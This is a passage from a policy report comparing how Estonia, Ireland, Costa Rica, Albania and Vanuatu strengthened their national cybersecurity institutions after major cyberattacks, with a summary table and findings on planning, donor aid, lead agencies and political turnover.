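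It is too soon to judge any of these responses. Even Ireland, which acted quickly, took two months to agree on new posts, and Costa Rica took three years to set up its directorate. Spending and staffing figures for 2027 will be better evidence than announcements made in the weeks after an attack.

### Patterns across the five countries

| Country | In place before | What the attack stopped | Main changes | Who paid | Later evidence |
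|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | CERT, plan for a NATO centre | Websites of government, banks and media, on and off for three weeks | Strategy and NATO centre (2008), lead agency (2011), law (2018) | Mostly Estonia | Handled heavy DDoS attacks in 2022, lost identity photos in 2021 |
| Ireland | National centre with 25 staff | Hospital IT, with recovery taking four months | More posts agreed (2021), outline of a law (2024) | Ireland | No comparable shutdown of the whole health service since |
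| Costa Rica | CERT, three office-hours staff | Tax and customs, then health records | Emergency (2022), directorate and SOC (2025), still no law | $25 million from the US, then each institution | Transport ministry hit in 2023, no institution paralysed in 2026 |
| Albania | Law and national authority | Online public services, then border records | New law and stronger authority (2024) | Albania, with US and Microsoft help | Several more attacks by the same group |
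| Vanuatu | CERT, strategy and cybercrime law | Government email and websites for about a month | Security agreement with Australia (2022), not ratified before the government fell | Australia helped with recovery | No public audit |

Plans made before an attack seem to speed up reform. Estonia already wanted a NATO centre, and Ireland was already reviewing its staffing. Costa Rica's members of parliament began their bill after the attacks, and the country still has no such law. But plans didn't prevent long outages in Albania or Vanuatu, where the government had the right plans but too few people to carry them out.

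In the first weeks after the attack, specialists and technical information were more useful than grants. Costa Rica got help against Conti within days, but the US didn't announce its $25 million until almost a year later, and spending it took longer still. Donor money was better suited to building the security operations centre (SOC), as long as Costa Rica's institutions can keep paying for it.

Naming a lead agency helps only where that agency has authority. Costa Rica's directorate can see attacks on ministries as they happen, but it learns about many attacks on municipalities only afterwards. Connecting the remaining municipalities to its monitoring would probably improve the country's security more than another national strategy would.

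Political turnover had mixed effects. Costa Rica's new president made responding to the attacks a national priority, while a change of prime minister delayed Vanuatu's agreement with Australia and a change of president ended the US review board. A government that wants its reforms to last should establish new bodies in law and fund their staff from the regular budget while ministers still remember the attack.
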